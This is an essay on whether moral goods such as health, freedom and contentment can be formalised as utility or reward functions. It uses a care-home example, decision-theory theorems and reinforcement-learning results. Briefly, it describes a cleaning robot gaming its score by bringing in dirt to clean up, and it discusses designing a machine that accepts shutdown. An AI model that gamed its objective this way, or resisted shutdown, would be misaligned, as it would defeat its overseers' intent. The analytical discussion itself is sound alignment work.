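# Representing hard-to-specify moral goods as objectives

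## What it means to turn a moral good into an objective

A moral good is something that people consider worth having more of for its own sake, such as happiness, health, freedom, beauty or fairness. An objective is a mathematical rule that determines which outcomes or actions count as better, so that a person, an institution or a machine can pursue them. Philosophers have argued about moral goods for well over two thousand years, mostly without equations, but equations become hard to avoid when someone wants to hand decisions over to a procedure, such as a formula for dividing a health budget or a computer system that plans its own actions. Someone then has to turn the good into an objective, and whether this is possible is still unsettled.

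Suppose a system manages a care home. It draws up the staff rota, plans meals and outings, and decides which doors lock at night and how often a carer checks on each resident. The owners want it to promote the residents' health, contentment and freedom of choice, but these goods often conflict. For example, a resident who broke a hip last winter may want to walk in the garden alone. Allowing the walk respects the resident's choice and probably makes them happier, but it also raises the chance of another fall. An experienced carer routinely decides such cases without a formula, whereas the system needs an objective to stand in for the carer's judgement.

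Objectives come in several forms. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If x and y are two ways the coming year in the home might go, U(x) > U(y) means that x is the better year. Representation theorems state the conditions under which a ranking can be represented by numbers. A reward function assigns numbers to the steps or outcomes of a machine's behaviour, such as a score for every hour of the day, and the goal of training or planning is then to make the total large.

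A proxy is a simpler or measurable objective used in place of the good itself. The care home might count reported falls because it can't measure health directly. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, give an example of what can go wrong. A designer who wants a clean floor might score a cleaning robot by the dirt it picks up, because weighing dirt is easier than judging whether a floor is clean. A clever robot will then bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up.

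### Four separate questions

Somebody who says that no formula could capture freedom of choice might be answering any of these questions:

1. Does any exact function capture the good, getting every comparison between outcomes right?
2. Does that function have a finite definition, one that would fit in some book or computer file, however long?
3. Can a person write that definition?
4. Can anyone compute the function's values, or at least estimate them?

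An objective can be completely defined and still be impractical to compute, as chess shows. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2022) defines a perfect evaluation that scores a won position 1, a drawn one 0 and a lost one −1. "Won" means that the player can force a win whatever the opponent does. Together with the rules of the game, this is a complete definition. Working backwards from finished games would in principle give every score, but nobody can do this for all of chess. Lichess' *Op1* describes new tables of perfect endgame play that fill 63 tebibytes but cover only about 1.3 per cent of the 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces. Full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon", and a game of chess starts with thirty-two pieces. Chess was still unsolved in December 2026, as the Hindustan Times noted in *Black is OK. White has a problem* (2026).

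This has done little harm in chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) proposed that a machine use a practical estimate of a position's value instead of the exact one, and programs that use estimates now play far better than any human. So a function can fail a strict version of the fourth question and still easily pass a lenient one.

A neural network that recognises faces takes the brightness of each pixel, multiplies and adds these numbers in a fixed order using millions of weights set during training, and produces an answer. The same picture always produces the same answer, so the network is an exact function, and a printout of its weights and wiring would be a finite definition of it. A computer can evaluate the function in a fraction of a second, but no programmer could have written the weights by hand. Although the function is exact, it captures "the same person"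 only approximately, because it sometimes mistakes one person for another.

Some functions are exact but cannot be written down in any finite text. For example, any endless series of coin tosses gives a function that maps each number n to the result of toss n. There are more possible endless series than finite texts, so almost all of these functions have no finite definition.

| | Exact function? | Finite definition? | Can a person write it? | Can anyone compute it? |
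|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect play in chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in full, though estimates work well |
| A face-recognition network | Yes | Yes, its weights and wiring | No | Yes, quickly |
| An endless series of coin tosses | Yes | Almost certainly not | No | No |
| Residents' freedom of choice | Disputed | Unknown | Nobody has | Rough estimates only |

### What failure to write a definition shows

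To formalise a moral good such as happiness or justice is to give it an exact mathematical definition. The most common argument that this is impossible is that people have tried for centuries to write down what these goods are, and every attempt has met a counterexample.

The first two steps are reasonable, and recent experience with machines supports them. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on fitting AI systems to human values, found that expressing what people want is hard whether researchers state it as values, goals or preferences. Even the wish for a self-driving car to drive safely and smoothly is hard to translate into machine language.

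The problem is in the last step, which assumes that if an exact definition existed, somebody would have managed to write it. Face recognition is a counterexample. People recognised faces effortlessly but could not state the rule they were using, and for decades they failed to program a good one by hand. Training eventually showed that a serviceable finite rule had existed all along. Failure to write a definition is therefore direct evidence about the third question, but it leaves the first two open.

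Centuries of failed attempts to define a moral good are evidence mainly against a short definition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts by giving equal odds to three possibilities: the good has a short definition, only a very long one, or none. Suppose also that the probability of all those attempts failing is 20 per cent in the first case, 95 per cent in the second and 100 per cent in the third. After the failure, Bayes' rule puts the three possibilities at about 9, 44 and 47 per cent. A short definition is now much less likely, but the odds between a long definition and none have hardly changed, because failure was almost as likely with a long definition as with none.

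So the argument from difficulty fails, but that is far from showing that a definition exists. The usual argument that one does exist starts from the brain. *Value is Complex and Fragile* observes that a brain is not infinitely complex, so some finite set of statements could describe the system that produces a person's judgements. With a complete map of that brain and a full understanding of its parts, a machine could in principle compute what the person would say about any finite set of outcomes.

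Even if all of this is true, it gives only a finite definition of one person's verdicts, including those given when tired, prejudiced or badly informed. A definition of the good needs a further premise connecting verdicts to goodness, for instance that the better outcome is the one people would choose after enough reflection. Someone who thinks goodness depends on more than what is in people's heads can accept the argument from the brain and reject that premise. The argument also doesn't show that the first question has a favourable answer. The solitary walk and the safer morning indoors may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. In that case, assigning each a single number can't represent the comparison correctly.

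The comparison with faces is also limited, because identity documents can show that a network has confused two people, but no similar record can show whether the walk in the garden was worth the risk. A learned function for residents' welfare might be exact, finite and quick to compute, and still be wrong in ways that nobody could demonstrate.

### The complexity of value thesis

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the best-known explanation of why a good is so hard to write down. It imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its user is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with an elderly mother trapped inside. The device cannot take instructions in English, so the user asks it to increase a physical quantity, the mother's distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear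 of the building. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck.

Each patch rules out one way the wish can end in disaster and leaves the others open. With enough patches, the wish becomes a "giant lookup table" holding the user's judgement of every possible course of events. The user wanted the mother alive, but also unburned and not terrified. The user also preferred that the family dog survive and had views about how much of a stranger's safety to trade for the mother's, and none of that was in the wish.

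Yudkowsky's conclusion is roughly that values can be formalised, since the judgements have a finite, though not small, Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that would generate them). Yudkowsky's answer to the second question is yes, at least for a person's judgements. In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky added that the essay was about how much information a machine's goals would have to contain, and that it had never claimed an advanced machine would fail to understand or predict human values.

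*Complexity of value*, a reference article, gives the fullest statement of the thesis. It argues that if a designer had to finish an AI's preferences in advance, with no further advice from people, those preferences would need a large amount of data. Its first evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. These do not seem to reduce to one another. For example, more freedom often makes people happier, so a machine with little power that was designed only to increase happiness might promote some freedom. A very powerful one would have more effective methods, such as keeping a large number of brains at maximum happiness, and would not need to promote freedom. Knowledge of the world, by contrast, may have a simple core, namely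 a preference for hypotheses that are simpler and that fit the evidence.

The list gives the thesis some support, and anyone who has seen the counterexamples to one-line theories of value will find it plausible. *Complexity of value* also argues more generally that most strings of data cannot be compressed. Far fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes has a description of 990 bytes. This is true of strings picked at random, but human values were not picked that way. Planetary motion also looked complicated until it was found to follow short laws. The article itself states that nobody can definitely establish the thesis without first settling what makes a value claim correct.

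The article adds a caveat related to the chess example. A very short program could perhaps pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until it found one resembling humanity. Value would then have a short definition, but running the program would take a hopelessly unrealistic amount of computing power. The article therefore limits its thesis to practical ways of building AI.

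Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, uses David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought" to argue that even a highly intelligent machine could not infer the missing information from facts alone, because a utility function contains information that an accurate picture of the world does not supply. Two machines could hold all the same facts about the care home, including what each resident would say if asked, and still rank the possible mornings in opposite orders. The facts might well include everything needed to define residents' welfare, but other definitions would fit the same facts, and something still has to select that one as the one to pursue.

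People seem able, in a sense, to pick out a moral good they can't specify, and how they do it is puzzling. Skalse and Shovelain point out in *Updating Utility Functions* that a person can talk and reason about human values without being able to define them or give a method for finding them. Shown many candidate utility functions, the same person might not be able to tell whether any of them was right. Yet the phrase "human values" means something. People similarly talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew its chemical composition, because they could point at samples of it. Skalse and Shovelain ask whether a designer could likewise point a machine at a utility function without stating it.

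The word "water", though, referred to a real substance. Whether "our values" refers to anything equally definite is a separate question, and the discussion of *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges the Is-Ought*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, treats it as one. People who think they are learning about their values assume that there is a fact to learn. If that assumption is false, the answer to the first question is no, however competently people seem to talk about their values.

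### A 2026 argument for impossibility

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) concludes, much more strongly than Yudkowsky, that "specifying a mathematically complete utility function is fundamentally *impossible*." Part of the argument is about how much work it would take to write one. There is no limit to the criteria that bear on even an ordinary purchase. Even with only 24 criteria, someone would have to score each option on qualities such as elegance or safety, decide whether sustainability counts three times as much as safety or only one and a half times, and work out whether the scores can simply be added. Most values are also implicit, so people cannot list them. These are good reasons to be pessimistic about the third question.

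Heylighen argues that a complete utility function is impossible because no physical computer could evaluate all the possibilities. With about 30 moves available at each of about 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games of chess by Heylighen's count. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take any of 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Real life doesn't even have these limits on the number of options and steps.

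The sums are right, but the conclusion does not follow, because a short rule can generate an enormous table of values. Russell and Norvig use square roots as an example. A table of square roots to fifteen decimal places would be enormous, but the rule for computing them takes only a few lines. To find the root of x, start with the guess z = 1 and keep replacing z with z − (z² − x)/(2z) until z² is close enough to x. This defines the square-root function without anyone having to work through all the numbers. In the care home, 24 scoring rules and 24 weights would likewise give a value to every possible weekly timetable, however many there were. Perhaps no one could find the right rules and weights, but the number of timetables would not be the reason.

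Heylighen's own second example counts against the inference. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. The product of 500 of these probabilities is the model's probability for a whole 500-word answer. The model therefore defines an exact number for each of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers without storing a table, and an ordinary data centre can compute any one of these numbers quickly. The numbers measure how likely a text is, not its moral worth, but they are values of a complete function on a space that nobody could list.

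The counting does rule out both finding the best option by checking every one and computing the exact value of an action whose consequences branch without end, such as leaving the garden door unlocked. Both limits apply to the strict version of the fourth question, and chess programs work despite them.

A more careful version of the claim would say that the criteria interact so irregularly that no rule much shorter than the table could reproduce the values. This is true of most functions on a large domain, but we can't infer from the size of the domain that it is true of human values. The square-root function has infinitely many inputs, yet a short rule computes it. There is also some evidence that human values can be represented more compactly, since whatever a carer uses to judge a new situation must fit in a brain, which has no room for 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries. Heylighen's own account of human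 judgement describes a mechanism of this kind, in which many internal selectors produced by evolution, such as taste and fear, screen out bad options before anyone has to consider them.

Heylighen adds that these selectors often conflict. A hungry person eats without restraint, but when less hungry remembers wanting to lose weight. On this view, no single utility function underlies such behaviour. This objection applies however many outcomes are possible, and it bears on the first question because a function can capture a good only if a consistent ranking exists.

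## Checking that a good can be ranked and given numbers

Economists and mathematicians have shown how consistent a ranking must be before a utility function can represent it. Their results hold for any kind of ranking, so they apply to "at least as good as" as well as to the preferences of Heylighen's dieter.

A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes x and y, either x is at least as good as y or y is at least as good as x. If both are true, x and y are equally good. A ranking is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that a ranking of finitely many outcomes has a utility function exactly when it is complete and transitive. Hibbard (2015) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that these two conditions are also enough for an infinite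 list of outcomes.

A simple way to construct the function is to number the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give outcome n the weight 1/2ⁿ. The utility of x is then the total weight of the outcomes worse than x. If x is better than y, then y and everything worse than y are worse than x, so x gets the larger total. Equally good outcomes have the same outcomes below them, so they get the same total.

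Some philosophers doubt transitivity. Larry Temkin has argued that different features can matter in different comparisons, so that one car beats a second on speed, the second beats a third on safety, and the third beats the first on beauty. A common reply is the money pump. Suppose a resident ranks the garden below the cinema, the cinema below a concert, and the concert below the garden. The resident will swap the garden for the cinema, then the cinema for the concert, and then pay a pound to swap the concert for the garden, ending up with the original outing and one pound less. This shows that circular preferences can lose people money, but not quite that goodness can't be circular. John Broome replies more directly that "better than" is transitive by its meaning, and that if a car's value seems to change from one comparison to the next, someone has left something out of its description.

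A utility function built this way gives only an order, which is not enough for decisions under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two gambles, each with two equally likely outcomes. The first gamble's outcomes have utilities 2 and 4, and the second's have 0 and 5, so the first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if only the order matters, the 5 could be replaced with a 10, and the second would then have the higher average, 5 against 3. Hibbard suggests ranking gambles by averaging whatever utilities represent the outcomes, so that completeness and transitivity would be the only conditions needed. But the ranking then depends on which of the infinitely many functions that fit the order is used. Unlocking the garden door is a gamble, so the care home needs utilities that represent more than an order.

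### Building a scale from gambles

Take three ways the year might go for the resident who broke a hip:

- Garden: a year of solitary walks without a fall.
- Indoors: a safe year without the walks.
- Fall: another broken hip and months in bed.

Suppose Garden is better than Indoors, and Indoors is better than Fall. To find out how much better, the designer asks an experienced carer to compare Indoors with a gamble that gives Garden with probability p and Fall otherwise. If p is close to 1, the gamble is better, and if p is close to 0, it is worse. Suppose the carer judges Indoors and the gamble equally good at p = 0.9. If we set u(Fall) = 0 and u(Garden) = 1, then u(Indoors) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

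With these numbers, if the resident has a 95 per cent chance of a year without a fall, unlocking the door has an expected utility of 0.95. That is higher than the 0.9 for keeping it locked, so the door should be unlocked. If the chance is only 85 per cent, the door should stay locked.

The designer chose the 0 and the 1 freely. Another designer might put Fall at 20 and Garden at 70, and Indoors would then have to be 65, because 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65. The second scale is 50 times the first plus 20, and it ranks every gamble the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related similarly, differing only in their zero and the size of a degree. On both utility scales, the step from Fall to Indoors is nine times the step from Indoors to Garden, and no permissible change of scale alters that ratio. Squaring the first set of numbers is not permissible, because it would keep the order but move Indoors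 to 0.81, and the door would then open at 85 per cent.

Because the zero is arbitrary, it is meaningless to say that one outcome is twice as good as another. The home also cannot add up the residents' utilities without a further assumption about how one person's scale compares with another's. Two residents might give identical answers about every gamble even though one would be delighted with the best outcome and the other would consider it only the least bad.

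The method also assumes that averaging is the right way to value a gamble. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) showed what would justify this. The ranking of gambles must be complete and transitive, and it must meet two more conditions:

- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a chance p of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, whatever outcome C fills the remaining probability.

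Their theorem states that a ranking of gambles over finitely many outcomes meets all four conditions if and only if some utility function on the outcomes ranks every gamble by its expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of that function are arbitrary. The proof follows the care-home example. By continuity, every outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Independence lets the designer replace each outcome with its matching gamble. Every option then reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and the option with the higher chance is better.

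Independence is the condition people most obviously break. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. Yet the second choice is the first with a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 removed from both options.

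A case from the economist Peter Diamond is more troubling for moral goods. Two residents want the last seat on an outing, and it would be equally good for either to go. Independence implies that tossing a coin for the seat is no better than giving it to the first resident, since either result of the toss is equally good. Most people think the toss is fairer. The standard reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "goes after a fair toss" and "goes because the manager picked" are different outcomes with different values, which removes the conflict. This reply is reasonable here, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a designer may redescribe outcomes whenever preferences violate a condition, the conditions no longer rule out any pattern of preferences.

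### Rewriting duties and rights as rankings

Much of ordinary morality consists of duties and rights, such as a carer's duty not to lie to residents, and these do not look like rankings of outcomes. Philosophers have a general method for turning them into rankings, called consequentialising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that they first treat an act's outcome as everything that would be the case if someone performed it, including the act itself, so the outcome of a lie includes the lie. They then rank the outcome of every permitted act above the outcomes of the forbidden alternatives. Hibbard proposes a similar method for machines, using a utility function that lowers the score of each possible history according to the number and severity of the rules the machine breaks in it.

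Suppose the system can stop two carers from each telling a resident one lie, but only by telling one lie itself. A function that subtracts a point for every lie told in the home gives −1 if the system lies and −2 if it stays honest, so lying ranks higher. Many people think lying here would violate the duty not to lie. A function that subtracts points only for the system's own lies gives −1 for lying and 0 for honesty, which matches their view. But each carer would need a different function, because each carer's duty concerns that carer's own lies.

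Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, considers the objection that a rewritten theory is no longer the same theory. Suppose someone hires a painter to turn a red house blue, and the painter leaves it red and builds an exact blue replica next door. Likewise, a ranking that agrees with a theory of duty about every act may still include claims about goodness that the theory does not. Brown thinks a defender of the method can reply by using "the good" as a technical term for whatever one ought to maximise. A theory of duty that agrees with the ranking about every act then implies that this good exists.

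Even on these generous terms, Brown proves that some theories cannot be rewritten as maximising one ranking that everyone shares. These include theories that give each person different aims, theories that allow dilemmas in which every available act is wrong, and theories that sometimes permit an act that is good enough but not the best. As an example of the last kind, suppose the home may use any weekly timetable that produces at least 80 per cent of the best available total welfare. If the available timetables score 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the first is permitted and the second is not. If the 120 is replaced with a 60, the threshold drops to 80, so both are permitted. A ranking that matched both results would have to put the first timetable above the second in one case and level with it in the other, so it could not be fixed.

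This limits what a ranking can express, but it is weak evidence against formalising duties. The 80 per cent rule is already a precise formula that a computer could follow, even though following it doesn't mean maximising a fixed ranking. Needing a different function for each person matters little to the designer of a single system, who has to write only one.

Critics also complain that the rewriting gets the reasons backwards. They think breaking a promise is bad because it is wrong, whereas the ranking makes it wrong because it is bad. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* (2022) argues that even standard Kantian and Aristotelian theories resist the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes others who accept that the rewriting may hide a theory's reasons but use it anyway, because a ranking lets them apply decision theory to uncertain cases. That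 seems fair for a machine as long as the ranking covers the case at hand, but the missing reasons matter when a new case comes up. For example, a resident with dementia asks where a long-dead spouse is, and the carer changes the subject. Whether that counts as a lie depends on why lying is wrong, and a penalty of one point per lie doesn't help to settle that.

### Strict priority

Suppose the owners decide that a year with more health is always better, however discontented the resident is, and that contentment only breaks ties. Let health h and contentment c each take any value from 0 to 1. This ranking is complete and transitive, yet the economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent it.

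Suppose such a function U existed. At each level of health h, contentment breaks ties, so U(h, 1) is greater than U(h, 0), and there is a gap between the two numbers. Any higher level of health ranks above both, so its gap lies entirely above this one, and no two gaps overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every level of health could be matched with a different fraction. But all the fractions can be put in an endless list, whereas the levels of health between 0 and 1 are too numerous to list, so U cannot exist.

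The ranking still has a short definition: the outcome with better health ranks higher, and contentment breaks ties. A computer can store the two numbers as a pair and apply this rule. So the good in Debreu's example can be fully formalised, even though a single number per outcome can't represent it.

Coarser measurement removes the problem when outcomes are certain. If the home records health in whole points from 0 to 100, U = 2h + c works, because one point of health adds 2 and contentment can add at most 1. Under risk, the same function fails to preserve strict priority. Suppose a concert would raise a resident's contentment from 0 to 1 but has probability q of lowering their health by one point. Going changes expected utility by 1 − 2q, so the function ranks going above staying home whenever q is below one half. Someone who gives health strict priority would refuse at any q above zero.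 That pattern of refusal violates continuity, so by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem no expected-utility scale can represent it.

It is doubtful that anyone should rank goods this way. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that they would cross a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill. Absolute prohibitions have the same difficulty, because many ordinary acts carry a tiny chance of killing an innocent person. If the home gave survival strict priority over everything else, it could never drive residents to the seaside for pleasure.

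In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) defend strict priority for one purpose, which is to build a machine that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the order, and is otherwise useful. If disobeying the order lowers utility by only a finite amount, a valuable enough task can outweigh that loss. They therefore let the value of shutting down depend on what the person has ordered, and put obedience strictly ahead of the task by using non-Archimedean utilities, which are scales on which some differences are infinitely larger than others.

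This definition works, and it shows that a designer can write strict priority down exactly, but the problem with risk remains. If the priority extended to the probability of disobedience, the machine would put unlimited effort into reducing a chance of one in a billion to one in two billion, and might never start its task. A designer who wants strict priority has to decide which acts it covers and how it applies when their consequences are uncertain.

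### Incomparable goods

Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) concludes from this that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. A utility function places all outcomes in a single order, and if Berlin is right, no such order exists. On this view, liberty and safety have no right weights for people to discover.

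Such values are hard to compare, but that could be only because we don't know enough about them. The best-known argument that some goods really are incomparable is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang developed. Suppose that neither the solitary walk nor the morning indoors is better, and that making the walk five minutes longer would improve it slightly. If the original walk and the morning indoors were equally good, the longer walk would be better than the morning indoors. But it doesn't seem to be, since five minutes hardly settles a choice between freedom and safety. So the original two options were not equally good either. Raz calls such options incomparable, while Chang thinks many of them stand in a fourth relation, "on a par".

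The argument depends on how sure one is that the longer walk is not better than the morning indoors. Two suitcases can feel about equally heavy, and adding a sock to one won't tell the traveller which is heavier, although both have exact weights. A carer who can't choose between the longer walk and the morning indoors may likewise be failing to detect a real difference in value. This is hard to rule out without a way to measure how good a morning is, so the argument makes incomparability plausible but doesn't prove it.

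Hibbard answers the general worry by noting that people do make such choices when they have to. Societies decide every year how much to spend on one person's education and another's health care. Hibbard also warns that if people leave gaps in the preferences they give a powerful machine, some non-human process will fill them. That warning is a good reason to tell the machine what to do in hard cases, but the fact that people choose isn't evidence that one option is better. A carer who has to finish a rota by nine o'clock will pick something even if the options are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues show that such forced choices can make a rational person look erratic.

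A designer who accepts incomparability can use a set of utility functions instead of one. One outcome then counts as at least as good as another only if every function in the set scores it at least as high. Suppose each morning gets one score out of ten for health and another for freedom, and any weight on health from 30 to 70 per cent is reasonable, with the rest on freedom.

| Morning | Health | Freedom | Total with 30% on health | Total with 70% on health |
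|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solitary walk | 4 | 9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Slightly longer solitary walk | 4 | 9.2 | 7.64 | 5.56 |
| Indoors, free to use the whole house | 8 | 5 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| Locked in the bedroom | 3 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The longer walk ranks above the shorter one at every weight, and both are incomparable with the morning indoors, as the small-improvement argument requires. The set still ranks the locked bedroom below every other option. A theorem also supports the method. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of expected-utility functions can represent any ranking of gambles that meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions apart from completeness, with a somewhat stronger form of continuity.

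Spizzirri concedes that several objectives can represent plural values, but argues that the problem returns when the system has to act. It must then use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. A hidden weighting would bring back the single scale, but choosing arbitrarily is less damaging than Spizzirri suggests. Brown argues that an option counts as one of the best if no alternative is better, even if it isn't at least as good as every alternative. If the walk and the morning indoors are incomparable, choosing between them by coin toss makes no mistake about their value. The system also doesn't need to ask a person about every decision, only about those where its functions rank the options differently. In the care home, the natural person to ask is the resident, whose freedom of choice is one of the goods at stake.

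However, a series of arbitrary choices can lead to a worse result. The system might swap the longer walk for the morning indoors, and later swap the morning indoors for the shorter walk. Each swap is between incomparable options, but the resident ends up with something worse than the original plan. One remedy is to forbid the system from accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Someone also has to choose the range of weights, and people may disagree about the 30 and the 70 as much as they did about a single weight. Incomparability therefore rules out a complete ranking and a single utility function, but a partial ranking can still be defined exactly and used.

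### Endless generations

The most serious failure occurs when the future has no end. An infinite sequence of generations can be scored by giving each generation 1 if it thrives and 0 if it struggles. Two principles for comparing such sequences seem hard to reject. The first is that a sequence becomes better if some generation does better and none does worse. The second is that a sequence remains equally good if two generations exchange scores, since nobody should count for less because of when they were born.

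The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete, transitive rankings satisfying both principles exist. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no real-valued function can represent any of them, using an argument that resembles Debreu's. They list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign a different one to each generation. For any number r between 0 and 1, S(r) is the sequence in which exactly the generations with fractions below r thrive. Letting one more generation thrive makes S(r) better, so there is a gap between the utilities of the original and improved sequences. For any larger number s, infinitely many generations thrive in S(s) but not in S(r). If the extra generation is not one of them, it can exchange scores with one that is, which leaves the sequence equally good by the second principle. The improved sequence is therefore still worse than S(s), in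 which all the same generations thrive and others do too. So each r has its own gap and the gaps do not overlap, which is impossible because there are more values of r than there can be separate gaps on the real line.

Here the designer cannot switch to a pair of numbers and a one-line rule, as they could with strict priority. William Zame (2007) and Luc Lauwers (2010) showed that any complete ranking satisfying the two principles would yield sets that nobody can construct. Mathematicians prove that such sets exist by using the axiom of choice, which guarantees that infinitely many selections can be made together without supplying a rule for making them. So nobody can write down a formula and prove that it gives a ranking of the required kind. In terms of the earlier questions, an exact ranking exists but has no usable finite definition.

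The impossibility arises only when all the requirements are imposed together. Without completeness, one sequence can be defined as at least as good as another if, after rearranging finitely many of its generations, every generation does at least as well as its counterpart. This definition satisfies both principles but cannot compare a sequence that alternates 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever with one that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1. Alternatively, a designer can give up equal treatment by counting each generation at, say, 99 per cent of the one before, which produces an ordinary utility function. Hibbard recommends avoiding infinite sets, arguing that finite ones are adequate for a finite universe. If there is a last generation, however distant, adding up the scores satisfies both principles. The impossibility is therefore a serious obstacle to a complete and impartial theory of an endless future, but it does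 not affect planning next year in a care home.

### Checks to run before choosing a function

A designer can test most of these conditions by questioning people who know the good well, such as the home's carers and residents.

1. Write down what an outcome includes before asking anything. If it matters who told a lie, or whether a coin toss decided who got the seat, put that in the description now, so that nobody can add it later to rescue a failed test.
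2. Ask for pairwise comparisons. A sample of 24 possible weeks gives 276 pairs, and a computer can search the answers for circles. Let people answer "neither is better" as well as "equal".
3. Follow every "equal" with a small improvement to one side. If the answer doesn't change, the options may be incomparable, and a set of functions is safer than one.
4. Test the scale on a gamble that played no part in building it. With Fall at 0 and Indoors at 0.9, an outcome at 0.45 should be exactly as good as an even chance of the other two. If people consistently place it elsewhere, averaging is the wrong rule for this good.
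5. Restate every absolute rule with odds attached. An owner who says that health always comes first should say whether that still holds for a one-in-a-million risk of a bruise.
6. Add and remove options. If the better of two timetables depends on what else is on offer, as it did under the 80 per cent rule, write the rule itself instead of looking for a fixed ranking.
7. Set a time horizon. If there is none, decide whether to discount later generations or to leave some futures unranked.

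## Choosing the form of objective for a system that acts over time

A utility function can rank whole years in the care home, but the system running the home acts thousands of times in a year. Designers therefore usually score behaviour step by step. The standard method is reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase its expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The total is then r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, so if γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1.

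In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If this is right, a designer who wants to promote health, contentment and freedom can represent all three in one signal and only has to find the right numbers for it.

### An aim that no Markov reward can express

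Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend on the present state and action but not on anything earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express. They considered three notions of a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all score higher than every other policy
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
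- a ranking of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions.

For each notion, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no matching Markov reward.

The paper's main example has two states and two actions, and it translates easily to the care home. A resident recovering from a broken hip should exercise exactly once a day, in either the morning or the afternoon. Let the morning rewards be a for exercise and b for rest, and the afternoon rewards c for exercise and d for rest.

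| Morning | Afternoon | Acceptable? | Reward for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Rest | Yes | a + d |
| Rest | Exercise | Yes | b + c |
| Exercise | Exercise | No | a + c |
| Rest | Rest | No | b + d |

The rewards in the two acceptable rows add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those in the two unacceptable rows. If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable total would be larger, so no choice of rewards works. For instance, giving a point for each session makes exercising twice the best policy. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor in every row.

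The difficulty disappears if the afternoon state records whether the resident exercised that morning. The designer can then give one point in the afternoon for exercise after a morning's rest, or for rest after a morning's exercise, and no points otherwise. The proof therefore applies to one description of the state, and designers can often choose a more detailed one.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's expected total is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, where the weight is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Requiring acceptable policies to tie with each other and score higher than the rest therefore gives a set of linear equations and inequalities, which a standard linear programming solver can solve or show to be unsolvable. They ran the test on random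 sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward.

Random sets are not much like moral aims, so these results don't show how often a real aim would fail. The test also needs a list of the acceptable policies, which would be unmanageable for a real home, since even 100 states with two actions give 2¹⁰⁰ policies.

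### When the reward hypothesis holds

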